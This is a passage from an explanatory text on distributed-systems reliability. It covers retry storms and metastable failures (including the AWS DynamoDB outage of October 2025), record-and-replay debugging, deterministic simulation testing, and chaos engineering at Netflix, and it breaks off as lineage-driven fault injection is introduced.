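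The derivation assumes that a retry takes as much work as the original request and that clients don't wait longer before each new attempt. It also assumes that the service works through a long queue in order, including requests that clients have already abandoned. This last assumption matters a great deal. If the service instead rejected any excess immediately and answered the rest in time, 400 of the 1,400 requests would fail. Even if clients retried all 400, the load in the next second would be 1,100, of which 100 would fail. The load after that would be 800, which is within capacity, so the storm would end.

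So the condition identifies systems where a storm can occur, but doesn't predict whether one will. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version, which also covers loops that reduce capacity. Above the safe level, the outcome depends on the size and length of the trigger. They tested this on a database with three copies of its data, whose clients sent about 6,200 requests a second and retried up to four times. Cutting the main server's processing power by 78% for ten seconds did no lasting harm. Cutting it by 80% for ten seconds left the database stuck for the rest of the 500-second test, with clients making about 20,000 attempts a second and only about 600 succeeding. The database recovered when the researchers ended the 80% cut one second earlier, or when they reduced the load by about 30%. Someone who had tested only the 78% cut could have concluded that the database was safe.

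### Retries on top of retries

In a decomposed system, a request may pass through several services that each retry failed calls. Suppose a customer's browser calls a website service, which calls the cart service, which calls the payment service, which calls a database. Each of the four callers makes up to three attempts. If the database fails every time, the payment service calls it three times for each call from the cart service, and the retries multiply in the same way at each earlier step. One click can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls to the database.

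*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives a formula for less extreme cases. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, and each of *d* layers retries up to *n* times, the load at the bottom grows by a factor of at most

((1 − *p*^(*n*+1)) / (1 − *p*))^*d*.

The expression inside the outer brackets is the average number of attempts a layer makes, 1 + *p* + *p*² and so on up to *p*^*n*. With two retries at each of four layers, the limits are:

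| Share of attempts that fail | Largest increase in load |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 9.4 times |
| 100% | 81 times |

On an ordinary day, the retries add almost no load and hide small failures from customers. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), points out that a team watching its daily error rate will see more retries as an improvement, even though they can turn a small outage into a retry storm. Three attempts is a sensible policy for any one team, but no team chose the 81 attempts that result when these policies combine.

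Decomposition makes this worse. If the website, cart and payment code were sections of one monolith, they would call each other directly and have little reason to retry. Only the browser and the code that calls the database would retry, so one click could produce at most nine database calls.

Teams can limit the damage without coordinating closely. *RetryGuard* (2025) tested a rule that turns off a service's retries when it rejects more than 20% of requests for 30 seconds, then gradually restores them once rejections fall. Each service in a small test application applied the rule independently. This prevented a retry storm and cut the peak number of running copies by a factor of nearly three, while healthy services kept their retries almost all the time. However, Brooker has doubts about policies that change during an overload, which Bronson and colleagues had proposed, because a system that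 behaves differently under stress is harder to reason about.

### Twenty-two outages

To find out how common metastable failures are, Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies. They looked for a temporary trigger and for something that kept the system overloaded after the trigger ended. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, where some of the researchers worked. Because the reports varied in detail, they had to use their judgment, and they marked several cases as only plausible.

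Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. The outages most commonly lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over about a decade were metastable failures.

We can't tell from these figures what share of all failures are metastable, because companies tend to publish reports on their worst incidents. AWS, for instance, commits to publishing one when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. The 21 cases are only about 3% of the reports searched, so metastable failures may be rare overall but common among the most serious outages.

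Many of the systems also weren't working exactly as designed when the outages began. Engineers' mistakes and undetected bugs triggered about 45% of the cases, and load spikes triggered about 35%. But correcting the mistake or bug didn't end the outage, because the overload no longer depended on it. In more than 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load, for example by rejecting requests.

Engineers who misunderstand the loop can make it stronger. In a 2014 outage of AWS's SimpleDB database, storage servers overloaded a locking service with repeated requests, then stopped retrying and stopped serving customers. Engineers later decided that the servers should keep retrying, which Huang and colleagues warn can amplify the next overload. At Spotify, engineers responded to a 2013 retry storm by adding detailed logging for failed requests, so they could see what was happening next time. In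 the next incident, the logging added to the load because each failure took more work to process.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in northern Virginia that lasted about 14 and a half hours. It began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. An automated system updates DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses. One program writes plans for these entries, and three independent copies of another program apply them.

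On October 19, one of the three copies was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the previous one, but by the time it updated DynamoDB's main regional address, a second copy had already applied a much newer plan. The first copy overwrote the newer plan with the old one. The second copy's routine clean-up then deleted old plans, including the one now in use. At 11:48 PM Pacific time, the directory entry for DynamoDB's main address became empty, and the automation couldn't repair it. The programs had followed their procedures, but the check at the start didn't protect against a delay this long.

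Engineers restored the directory by 2:25 AM, which fixed the original fault, but customers still couldn't start new virtual machines on EC2, AWS's service for renting them. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease, a temporary record of responsibility, for each physical server. It needs DynamoDB to renew these leases, and many had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the manager began to replace them, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished. It then queued more work to retry them and entered what AWS calls "a state of congestive collapse".

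AWS's account closely fits the definition of "metastable", though AWS doesn't use the word. The trigger had ended and the manager was working as designed, yet it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

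That recovery left another system with a large backlog of network settings to send to new virtual machines, and it didn't catch up until 10:36 AM. In the meantime, some new machines entered service before their network connections worked. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed, so AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, kept removing working equipment and putting it back. The changing results also put more load on the health-check system, which slowed down and caused more removals. Engineers stopped the removals at 9:36 AM by switching off the automatic removal of capacity, a feature meant to protect customers from failures.

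Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so the services contained some of the damage. But the fault in DynamoDB's directory lasted only about two hours and 40 minutes, and most of the outage came after the repair. AWS plans to fix the directory fault, test the lease manager's recovery, and limit incoming work based on queue length. In its account, AWS doesn't explain which earlier measures failed, or whether anyone had foreseen that the lease manager could get stuck.

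### Predicting which systems can get stuck

Brooker thinks the 2021 paper is important but objects that it overstates its novelty. People who work on control systems, health care and operations research already knew about such failures, he writes, and AWS had worked hard on them for a decade, usually under other names. He suggests that programmers would find these failures easier to avoid if computer science had grown out of the mathematics of control systems instead of algorithms and discrete mathematics. Several later papers have borrowed from the mathematics of control systems.

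In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, most of them researchers at AWS, tried to identify vulnerable settings before a failure occurs. Their example is a single server that handles ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. In a simulation, they raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to five. A server with room for 150 requests in its queue was still stuck half an hour later, but one with room for only 35 recovered.

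A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to process, by which time every client has given up. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so replies still arrive in time. Both versions satisfy the condition for a possible storm, since 6 × 5 = 30 is greater than 10, but that condition assumes requests time out while waiting, and with the shorter queue they don't. The longer queue caused the failure here, although it may look safer because it turns away fewer customers during a surge.

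Engineers can't find such settings by testing alone, because there are too many combinations of queue length, timeout, retry limit and load. Isaacs and colleagues therefore start with a rough mathematical model that takes seconds to analyze. They check the suspicious settings in a simulation, then on real machines running a dummy service, and finally on the actual system. The earlier steps are less accurate. After the surge, for example, retries made up a 20% larger share of requests on the real machines than in the simulation, and the researchers hadn't yet explained why.

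*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) defines the idea mathematically. A system is metastable if it has two or more groups of states, settles into one of them quickly, and takes far longer to move to another. For the server, one group has a short queue and the other has a full queue with many retries. Alvaro and colleagues note that the standard model of a single queue without retries can't behave this way. If requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them, even a full queue empties fairly soon.

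An example from Alvaro and colleagues shows how much difference retries make. A server can handle ten requests a second and receives 9.5, and a temporary surge leaves about 100 in the queue. Without retries, the queue would shrink by an average of half a request per second and empty in roughly 200 seconds. In a simulation where clients retried three times, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge. The model also predicts how long recovery will take if operators limit the load. When Alvaro and colleagues limited the load to eight requests a second, the server recovered quickly.

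AWS engineers have used these methods on real services and say they can now find and reproduce metastable effects in hours instead of weeks. Models with three or fewer servers reproduced many of the problems. This should help people inspect large systems, but they still have to choose which few of the thousands of services to model. The methods also cover only retry storms in systems that answer requests, while the loops in the October outage also involved expired leases and health checks.

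### Proving that a system will recover

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) aims for a test that doesn't depend on a particular cause. It ignores what a program computes and represents only the flow of work, as tokens moving between queues. In one example, a server handles three requests per round. If more than four are waiting, some time out and clients send up to three copies. Suppose ten requests arrive at once and customers send no new ones after that. The server handles three, leaving seven, and clients send three copies, which brings the queue back to ten. This repeats every round, so the server stays busy forever without any new requests from customers.

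They prove that a system in their model can be metastable only if it contains a feedback cycle, meaning that some queue's length depends on its own earlier length. Without a cycle, the output depends only on the last few inputs. If two copies of the system started in different states and received the same inputs, they would soon behave identically, so neither could be stuck. An inspector can therefore rule out metastable failure by showing that there are no cycles. Finding a cycle doesn't prove there is a problem, because an ordinary queue's length also depends on its earlier length, and ordinary queues don't get stuck.

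To check a system that does have cycles, the researchers propose comparing its normal starting state with every other state it can reach. This always gives an answer in their model, but the number of states grows very quickly. Three queues that can each hold 100 requests have about a million possible combinations of lengths. Testing a system with bigger and bigger surges is not enough either, because one of the model systems gets stuck only after it receives exactly five requests in one round and four in the next.

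*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a metastable fault as a cycle of components that would each recover if the others behaved well, but whose attempts to recover can disturb the next component in the cycle. After a shock, each one may be waiting for another to settle first, like the two services described earlier that each promise to confirm an order once the other has confirmed it. The paper proves that every metastable failure requires such a fault, but that the fault doesn't always cause a failure, because the outcome depends on timing. In a retry storm, for example, the server might avoid the failure by answering new requests before repeated ones.

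Farahbakhsh and colleagues' main case comes from a large gaming platform, where a manager program was meant to keep enough machines active. After several machines crashed, the rest became too overloaded to send their regular "I'm alive" messages. The manager treated them as dead, put them to sleep and woke others. But waking a machine took longer than putting one to sleep, so the machines that were still active became overloaded too. The number of active machines kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered. The cause was not apparent in the code of either the manager or the machines. Farahbakhsh and colleagues count this as a metastable failure, although the visible symptom was oscillation rather than constant overload.

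The researchers designed a new manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager checks for messages every 10 seconds, the delay must be longer than 70 seconds. They prove that the system will then recover from any temporary wave of crashes, even if the designer doesn't know that busy machines stop sending messages. However, they prove this for a simplified model, not the platform's real software, and they assume that all crashed machines eventually return, that commands arrive reliably, and that overload disappears as soon as enough machines are active.

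This work offers some support for local reasoning. The researchers say that engineers can look for these faults by checking pairs of components and then checking whether the harmful effects form a cycle, which is much easier than analyzing every possible behavior of the whole system. But the engineers have to know every way one component affects another. In an older incident the researchers describe, an air-conditioning failure made a processor overheat, so a program put its machine to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. The machine's temperature linked the two programs, but designers rarely model temperature, and a dependency graph would not show it.

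### Monoliths get stuck too

A metastable failure requires a feedback loop, which can run within a single service without crossing a network. The case from inside Twitter happened in one service that had been running for years. During a load test, its queue grew longer, so the program held more data in memory and spent more time on garbage collection, which finds and frees memory the program no longer uses. This left less time for requests, and the queue grew further. Operators reduced the load below its pre-test level, but the success rate stayed below its target until they restarted the service.

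Twitter's standard tools recorded the load, the success rate and the time spent on garbage collection, but not the length of the queue, which was a central part of the loop. Huang and colleagues had to calculate it using Little's law, under which the average number of requests in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If 500 requests arrive every second and each stays for 0.2 seconds, there are about 100 in the system. They then reproduced the failure in a single Java program on one machine, so it can happen without decomposition.

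A monolithic shop could also suffer a retry storm if customers kept pressing "Buy" on a slow page, or if its database lost a cache. Nobody appears to have measured whether decomposed systems suffer metastable failures more often. Huang and colleagues didn't sort their cases by architecture, and the companies that publish incident reports mostly run large distributed systems. Decomposition probably raises the risk, because it adds timeouts, queues and layers of retries, and because one overloaded service can overload others, but it also gives operators more places to limit the load. Huang and colleagues note that a loop running through several services is harder to recognize. Restarting one service may not break the loop if the others immediately send back the same work.

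## Can a failure in a distributed system be reproduced?

The AWS outage of October 2025 began because one copy of a program ran slowly at the wrong moment. If engineers had run the same programs again with the same plans, probably nothing would have gone wrong. Software is nondeterministic if the same starting state and requests can lead to different results. Faults in such software are hard to study because an engineer who can't reproduce a fault can't watch it closely or be sure that a repair worked.

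### Why the same requests can end differently

The online shop can behave differently from one run to the next for several reasons. The network may deliver two customers' requests to the stock service in either order. Clocks on different machines disagree, and code that reads the time gets a different value on every run. Within one service, several threads (sequences of instructions that share memory) may run at once, and the operating system controls when each one pauses. Programs draw random numbers, for example to set how long they wait before a retry. A machine can also crash between any two steps, such as charging a card and recording the charge.

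Even short programs can combine in a huge number of ways. Suppose two processes take ten steps each. Each process's own steps stay in order, but the two sets can interleave in any pattern. Choosing which ten of the 20 positions belong to the first process fixes the whole order, so the number of possible orders is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

A third process with ten steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

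Most of these orders usually give the same result, because most steps don't affect each other. But suppose two checkouts want the last pair of shoes, and each reads the stock count and then writes a lower one. These four steps can run in six orders, and four of the six sell the same pair twice because both checkouts read the count before either writes it. This may require the two reads to happen within a few milliseconds of each other, so the shop's software could pass thousands of tests and still fail when many customers are buying at once.

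### Which event came first

To repeat a failure, engineers need to know the order of events, and timestamps from different machines don't settle it. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that doesn't depend on clocks. One event "happened before" another if any of these is true:

- Both are in the same process, and the first came earlier.
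- The first is the sending of a message, and the second is its arrival.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

Suppose a customer changes her email address while the shop is processing her order, and the services send three messages:

1. The cart service asks the payment service to charge her card.
2. After charging it, the payment service asks the email service to send a receipt.
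3. After sending message 1, the cart service gives the email service her new address.

Sending message 1 happened before receiving message 2, because a chain connects them through the payment service. But no chain connects sending message 2 with sending message 3, so neither happened before the other. The two messages can reach the email service in either order, and if message 2 arrives first, the receipt goes to the old address.

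Suppose the payment service sends message 2 a second before the cart service sends message 3, but the payment service's clock is two seconds fast. An engineer who sorted the messages by timestamp would put message 3 first and wrongly expect the receipt to have gone to the new address.

Lamport's alternative was a logical clock, which is a counter. Each process adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the result to each message it sends. A process that receives a higher number than its own raises its counter to that number before adding one. If only sends and receives count as events, the cart service sends message 1 at count 1 and message 3 at count 2, while the payment service receives message 1 at count 2 and sends message 2 at count 3. An event that happened before another always has a lower number, but a lower number doesn't always mean an event happened first. Message 3 has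 a lower number than message 2, although neither happened before the other. The numbers are still good enough for repeating a run, as long as each process also records the order in which it received messages.

### Recording one machine

The most direct way to repeat a failure is to record it. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that does this for Linux programs and began at Mozilla. Processors are mostly deterministic, so rr doesn't need to record every instruction. It records the results of system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to read a file, the time or a network message. It also records when the operating system interrupted the program, using a processor counter to measure how far the program had got. To avoid conflicts between threads, rr runs only one at a time and records each switch.

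During replay, the program executes its instructions again. When it reaches a system call, rr skips the call and puts the recorded result into memory. An engineer could therefore replay the payment service's part in a double charge without contacting the bank, and could step backwards from a wrong value to the instruction that wrote it.

O'Callahan and colleagues measured running times as multiples of normal speed.

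| Task | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Firefox form tests | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| File-server network test | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Building a program from source | 7.85 | 11.93 |

The last task was so slow partly because it normally uses several processor cores. It also starts 2,430 processes, most of them short-lived, and rr takes time to set up its faster recording method in each. Many developers use rr every day on large programs such as Firefox, but O'Callahan and colleagues assume that the recorded program won't try to subvert the recording, so an auditor who distrusted the programmers could not fully rely on rr.

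### Recording many machines

Reproducing a failure in a distributed system requires a recording from each machine and a way to line the recordings up. *Replay Debugging for Distributed Applications* (Geels, Altekar et al., 2006) describes liblog, a tool that does both. It intercepts a program's calls to the standard C library and logs the results. It also saves the full contents of every incoming message, so engineers can replay one process without the sender's log. Each outgoing message carries a logical clock, and a central console uses these clocks to replay the processes together so that no message is received before it is sent.

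Recording added about a microsecond to even the simplest call and about 16 bytes to each message. It cut the maximum rate at which a program could send small independent messages by about 18%, but barely affected ordinary downloads. The researchers' own applications produced only 3 to 6 megabytes of log an hour. The log grows with the traffic, so a service that received 10 megabytes a second would have to save 864 gigabytes a day before compression. Geels and colleagues consider the method unrealistic for streaming video or databases. The method would also be awkward for a shop that has promised never to store card numbers, because the payment service's log would contain them.

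The recordings revealed problems that testing had missed. One application, Chord, spreads stored data over many machines, and its programmers had assumed that every machine could reach every other. On a real network, some pairs of machines were permanently disconnected, which led to inconsistent routes. Replay showed that the code was working as designed but messages were being lost in an unexpected pattern. Simulation had not exposed the problem because every machine in the simulator could reach every other.

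An engineer who replays 62 machines still has 62 programs to watch. *Friday*, by Geels, Altekar and colleagues, describes a follow-up system that lets the engineer write a check covering all of them. In Chord, for example, the machines form a ring, and each one records its successor and predecessor. The engineer can have the system report whenever one machine lists another as its successor but the second doesn't list the first as its predecessor. These mismatches also occur briefly when a new machine joins a healthy ring, so the engineer has to decide how long a mismatch must last to count as a fault.

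On one workstation, replaying the 62 machines took about three times as long as the original run. Running a check during replay slowed it by a further factor of 1.5 to 9, depending on which of the three checks was used. At those rates, six minutes of activity would take about 19 minutes to replay without checks and nearly three hours with the slowest check.

That may be worth it for an unexplained failure. Unlike logs and traces, a full recording lets engineers rerun the failure to answer questions they think of afterwards. The shop could use one to explain Tuesday's double charge, if it was recording at the time.

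### Simulating everything from one seed

Deterministic simulation testing lets programmers look for failures without waiting for them to occur in the real system. They run all the parts in a simulation where they control every source of variation, so they can repeat any failure that occurs there.

To test the shop this way, they would run all five services on one thread in one process, so that only one thing happens at a time. The services would send messages, save files and read the time as usual, but through simulated versions of the network, disk and clock. The simulator keeps a list of pending events, such as messages in transit and timers due to expire. It repeatedly picks the next one, moves the simulated clock forward and runs the code that handles the event.

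All the random choices come from a formula that turns one starting number, called the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same series. These numbers determine how long each message takes, whether the network loses it, when a machine crashes and when a disk returns bad data. A run with seed 8471 might go like this:

| Simulated time | Event | Simulator's random choice |
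|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Cart asks payment to charge order 1042 | Deliver after 40 ms |
| 40 ms | Payment charges the card and replies | Lose the reply |
| 5,000 ms | Cart stops waiting and tries again | Deliver after 10 ms |
| 5,010 ms | Payment charges the card again | None needed |

A check that runs after every event finds two charges for one order and reports the seed. Anyone who runs the same code with seed 8471 gets the same lost reply and double charge, and can add logging or pause at any step. The five-second wait takes almost no real time because the simulated clock jumps over it.

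Programmers can also make rare faults common in the simulator. Suppose a bug appears only when the network loses a reply and the payment service then crashes during the retry, and each fault independently affects one checkout in 100,000. A shop with 20,000 checkouts a day would see the bug about once in 1,400 years. If the simulator makes each fault happen 10% of the time, the bug appears about once in 100 checkouts.

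### FoundationDB and TigerBeetle

The engineers behind FoundationDB, a distributed database, pioneered this method. *Correct and robust, choose both* quotes them as saying they built the database only in simulation for its first 18 months, before it sent a real network packet. According to FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing*, they run tens of thousands of simulations a night, each usually simulating about ten times as much time as it takes to run. They once competed informally to design the most revealing faults. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", cuts the network connections of some randomly chosen machines one by one, then restores them one by one in a random order.

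FoundationDB estimates that it has run the equivalent of a trillion processor-hours of simulation. The estimate accounts for how much more intense the simulated failures are than real ones, so it is larger than the computing time actually used, as a million processors would need 114 years to run for that many hours.

*What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024) quotes Will Wilson, who worked on the simulator, as saying customers only ever reported one or two bugs. That is impressive if true, but Wilson has since moved to Antithesis, which sells simulation testing, and customers don't report every bug they run into.

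There is better outside evidence on TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Its simulator runs the database's real code and can examine the internal state of every copy. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) gives an example in which a majority of copies answer customers normally while the rest are stuck. A test that only sent requests from outside would miss this failure. The simulator also checks whether damaged copies can repair each other when each has lost six of nine data blocks but every block survives on at least one copy. TigerBeetle runs some checks in production too, but leaves the most thorough ones to the simulator because gathering information from the whole cluster can take a lot of resources.

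TigerBeetle's *November in TigerLand* (2024) reported that the company had dedicated 1,000 processor cores to the simulator by late 2024. The company also paid Kyle Kingsbury, who tests databases from outside with a tool called Jepsen, to look for faults. In *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, Kingsbury (2025) reports seven crashes and two faults that affected the correctness of results. But the database appeared to keep its central promise about the order of transactions and was exceptionally resilient to disk corruption.

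The more serious of the two correctness faults made some searches that combined several conditions leave out matching records. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why the simulator had missed it. To simplify checking, the programmers had chosen the searches in advance and made every test record match exactly one of them. Matching records were therefore always next to each other in the database's indexes. The fault appeared only when the database had to skip ahead in one index to catch up with another, which never happened in the tests. The simulator found the fault easily after the programmers let it create arbitrary records and searches and compared the results with a detailed model.

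### Controlling the whole computer

FoundationDB and TigerBeetle wrote their databases with simulation in mind, but most companies have existing software that reads real clocks and runs many threads. Adapting it for simulation can be hard because some languages introduce randomness. Go's runtime, for example, deliberately schedules tasks in random order, and Polar Signals had to modify it before they could use simulation testing.

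Antithesis instead controls the machine underneath the software. Pshenichkin's *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?* describes how Antithesis runs all of a customer's services inside one virtual computer, on a single processor core. The services see a simulated network and a clock whose time depends only on what the virtual computer has done so far. The engineers wanted to drive this clock by counting instructions, but found that the processor miscounted about one instruction in a trillion. On a core running a billion instructions a second, that would be one error every 17 minutes, so they had to find workarounds. A processor with 96 cores can run 96 of these virtual computers at once, each trying a different sequence of events.

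The virtual computer has no internet connection. According to Antithesis' *Handling external dependencies*, customers have to supply outside services as programs that run inside it or replace them with imitations. By default, the computer has 10 gigabytes of memory for all the services together. The online shop might fit, but Meta's 12 million running copies of services would not.

Simulation testing has continued to spread. In December, Jepsen (2025) added support for running its tests inside Antithesis. According to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), Amazon's engineers had to make the code of a new distributed database fully deterministic before testing it in simulation. They concentrated on error handling because their experience and earlier research suggested that most bugs in complex distributed systems occur there. *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025) describes a simulator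 that compresses hours or days of a blockchain's operation into seconds or minutes.

Engineers also have to check that a simulator is deterministic. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes drawing one last random number at the end of each run as a fingerprint. If one of two runs with the same seed has drawn more random numbers than the other, their fingerprints will almost certainly differ. The engineers once found a violation of determinism and treated it as a high priority. Simulators of physical machines can be less reliable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that their physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing can all make results vary between runs.

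### What a simulator can miss

A simulator can repeat the failures it produces, but it can't directly replay a failure from the real shop. To investigate Tuesday's double charge without a recording, engineers would have to run many seeds and hope that one produced the same fault. A seed can also stop being useful when programmers change the code, because a new line that draws one extra random number may change every later choice in the run. To keep testing for the fault, programmers need to write a separate test that specifies the failed run's exact events.

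The simulated world is only as realistic as its designers' knowledge of the real one. If the imitation bank always replies within a second, the tests won't show what the shop does when the real bank takes a minute. A simulated service that finishes all its work instantly can't become overloaded, so a retry storm won't appear unless someone has modelled how long the work takes.

Someone also has to define what counts as a failure. The run with seed 8471 would have looked normal if nobody had written a check for double charges. Even with good checks, Wilson says it is "terrifyingly easy" to build a simulator that seems to test a great deal but explores few of the system's possible states. At FoundationDB, most of the work on the simulator went into finding and fixing gaps in the tests.

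### One controller for many parts

Engineers can use these methods to make a decomposed system's failures repeatable, but usually by giving up some of its parts' independence during the test. FoundationDB's simulator puts a whole cluster into one process, and Antithesis puts all the services into one virtual computer. With liblog, each machine makes its own recording, but one console still coordinates the replay. This is fairly easy for a database that one company writes and controls, but much harder for a business whose services belong to many teams and depend on outside suppliers, such as the shop's bank, that won't hand over their software.

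As with tracing, decomposition makes part of the job easier, because components that communicate only through messages give engineers an obvious place to record inputs or substitute a simulated network. *Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model* (2025) uses this property to run message-passing components in one thread and replay their failures exactly. Threads that share memory are harder to replay because any memory access might affect another thread, so rr and liblog run threads one at a time. A monolith with many threads can therefore be harder to replay at full speed than a single-threaded service, though the monolith needs only one recording.

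Putting the parts under one controller also changes their timing and replaces some of the real equipment. So Amazon's engineers also test Aurora DSQL after deploying it. They cause faults while it is under load to check that it handles them as the simulation predicted.

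## What do deliberately caused failures reveal?

The online shop's designers may have intended checkout to keep working without the email service, and a dependency graph shows that the cart service calls the email service. Engineers can't tell from the design or the graph whether customers can still buy shoes when the email service is down. They can find out through chaos engineering, which here means cutting off the email service for a few real customers and watching what happens.

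Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, explain why Netflix, where they worked, experiments on its live system. Written specifications of a distributed system never cover every input, and Netflix is too large to copy into a test environment. Even a full copy would differ from the original, partly because simulated customers don't behave like real ones. Basiri and colleagues recommend treating all the services as a single system and measuring its output, which makes chaos engineering a form of whole-system inspection.

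Alvaro and Tymon argue in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that proving each service correct would not replace these experiments. Programmers still have to decide how long a service should wait for a missing reply and what it should do next, and they can make serious mistakes in these decisions even if every service is correct by itself. The code that handles such cases seldom runs, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed for a long time.

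### Chaos Monkey

Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen copies of its services while customers are using them. It runs during business hours, when any problems it exposes are easier to deal with. By August 2012 it had switched off more than 65,000 copies in live and test environments, usually without anybody noticing, according to a Netflix announcement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012).

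Netflix engineers quoted by the IEEE Computer Society describe one case that people did notice. Engineers had manually patched a server that helped keep Netflix's network directory up to date. When Chaos Monkey switched it off, Amazon automatically supplied a replacement without the patches, which caused an incident. The replacement plan worked, but someone reading it would not have known about the patches.

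A related program, Latency Monkey, slowed services down instead of switching them off. Hochstein (2018) writes in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* that it was too dangerous to use. Netflix moved to experiments that affect only selected customers.

### One experiment on the shop

To run such an experiment, the shop's engineers first choose a measurable output that shows whether the whole system is working. Netflix uses the number of videos customers start per second, and Basiri and colleagues suggest completed purchases per second for an online shop. The engineers then predict that customers will complete purchases at the normal rate without the email service.

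The engineers randomly put 1% of customers in a test group and another 1% in a control group. When a request arrives from the test group, the software that first receives it labels it, and the services pass the label along as they do a trace identifier. If the cart service tries to call the email service for a labelled request, a library returns an error instead. The email service keeps running for everyone else. The engineers compare purchases in the two groups, and a program ends the experiment early if the test group does much worse.

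The size of the groups matters. Suppose the shop handles 20,000 checkouts a day and 3% normally fail. With 1% of customers in each group, each group has about 200 checkouts a day, of which six fail. If every checkout failed without the email service, the engineers would soon notice. But if only an extra 2% failed, the test group would have about ten failures a day, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one day in seven. With 10% of customers in each group, the engineers would see about 100 failures against 60, which chance would almost never produce. However, the shop would lose about 40 sales that day instead of four, and it would lose just as many by running the smaller experiment for ten days. Hochstein describes this dilemma at Netflix, where engineers learned nothing from experiments that were too small and hurt customers needlessly with ones that were too large.

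The result also depends on how the email service fails. If the cart service gets an immediate error, it can finish the checkout and send the receipt later. If it gets no answer and waits ten seconds, the customer may press "Buy" again.

### What Netflix's experiments found

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that runs experiments of this kind. For each experiment, the platform creates two small copies of the service that makes the calls, one for the test group and one for the control group. If the original service runs on 180 servers, each copy runs on two.

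The researchers first let service teams design their own experiments, but few did. They then built Monocle, a tool that works out each service's dependencies from traces, metrics and settings, and chooses experiments automatically. It tests three faults: an error, a delay just under the caller's time limit, and a delay just over it.

These experiments revealed several badly chosen time limits and some services that were more critical to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment, the platform delayed a call by about 900 milliseconds. Each waiting call occupied a thread, and the service soon ran out of threads. It then gave every customer a fallback, a default answer such as a list of popular films instead of personal recommendations. Netflix's library provides ten threads by default, and if each waits 900 milliseconds, a server can make only about 11 such calls a second.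 The time limit was far longer than the call normally needed, so the solution was to shorten it. The limit caused a problem only in combination with the number of threads, so an engineer checking the two settings separately could easily miss it.

Collecting the settings in one place also helped, even without an experiment. One service was set to give up on a call after 1,000 milliseconds, although the code making the call could take up to 4,000. This mismatch may be acceptable for an unimportant call, but somebody should choose it deliberately.

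Basiri and colleagues don't report how many weaknesses they found or how many outages they prevented. Engineers had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which was often slow and tedious. Monocle avoids experiments it classifies as unsafe, such as cutting off a service when the caller has no fallback. It therefore mostly tests failures that engineers already expect the system to survive.

A system that survives one form of a failure may not survive another. In one experiment, Netflix coped well when a service returned errors. But Netflix also had an incident in which all of that service's servers were missing from the directory that other services use to find them. The experiment had not covered this case because the experiment platform could imitate only one kind of error at each point.

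### Too many combinations to try

Some weaknesses appear only when several services fail together. The table shows the number of possible combinations in a system of 100 services, and how long it would take to test them one at a time, at one hour each and 40 hours a week.

| Services failing together | Combinations | Time to test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 2.5 weeks |
| Two | 4,950 | 2.4 years |
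| Three | 161,700 | 78 years |
| Any number, including none | 2^100, or about 10^30 | Longer than the age of the universe |

The table assumes that each service either works or doesn't. Allowing for slow services as well would raise the last count to 3^100.

Engineers can choose combinations of failures at random, but they will then waste most of their time on uninteresting ones. They can also ask experts. Alvaro and Tymon describe specialists who interview each team, study traces and work out where the system seems weak. This method finds faults, but such specialists are scarce, and their understanding of the system stays in their heads.

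### Reasoning backwards from success

Lineage-driven fault injection automatically chooses which combinations of failures to test. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues adapted it for Netflix, as described in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016). The method starts with a successful request and identifies what contributed to its success, because only the loss of a contributor could have made the request fail.

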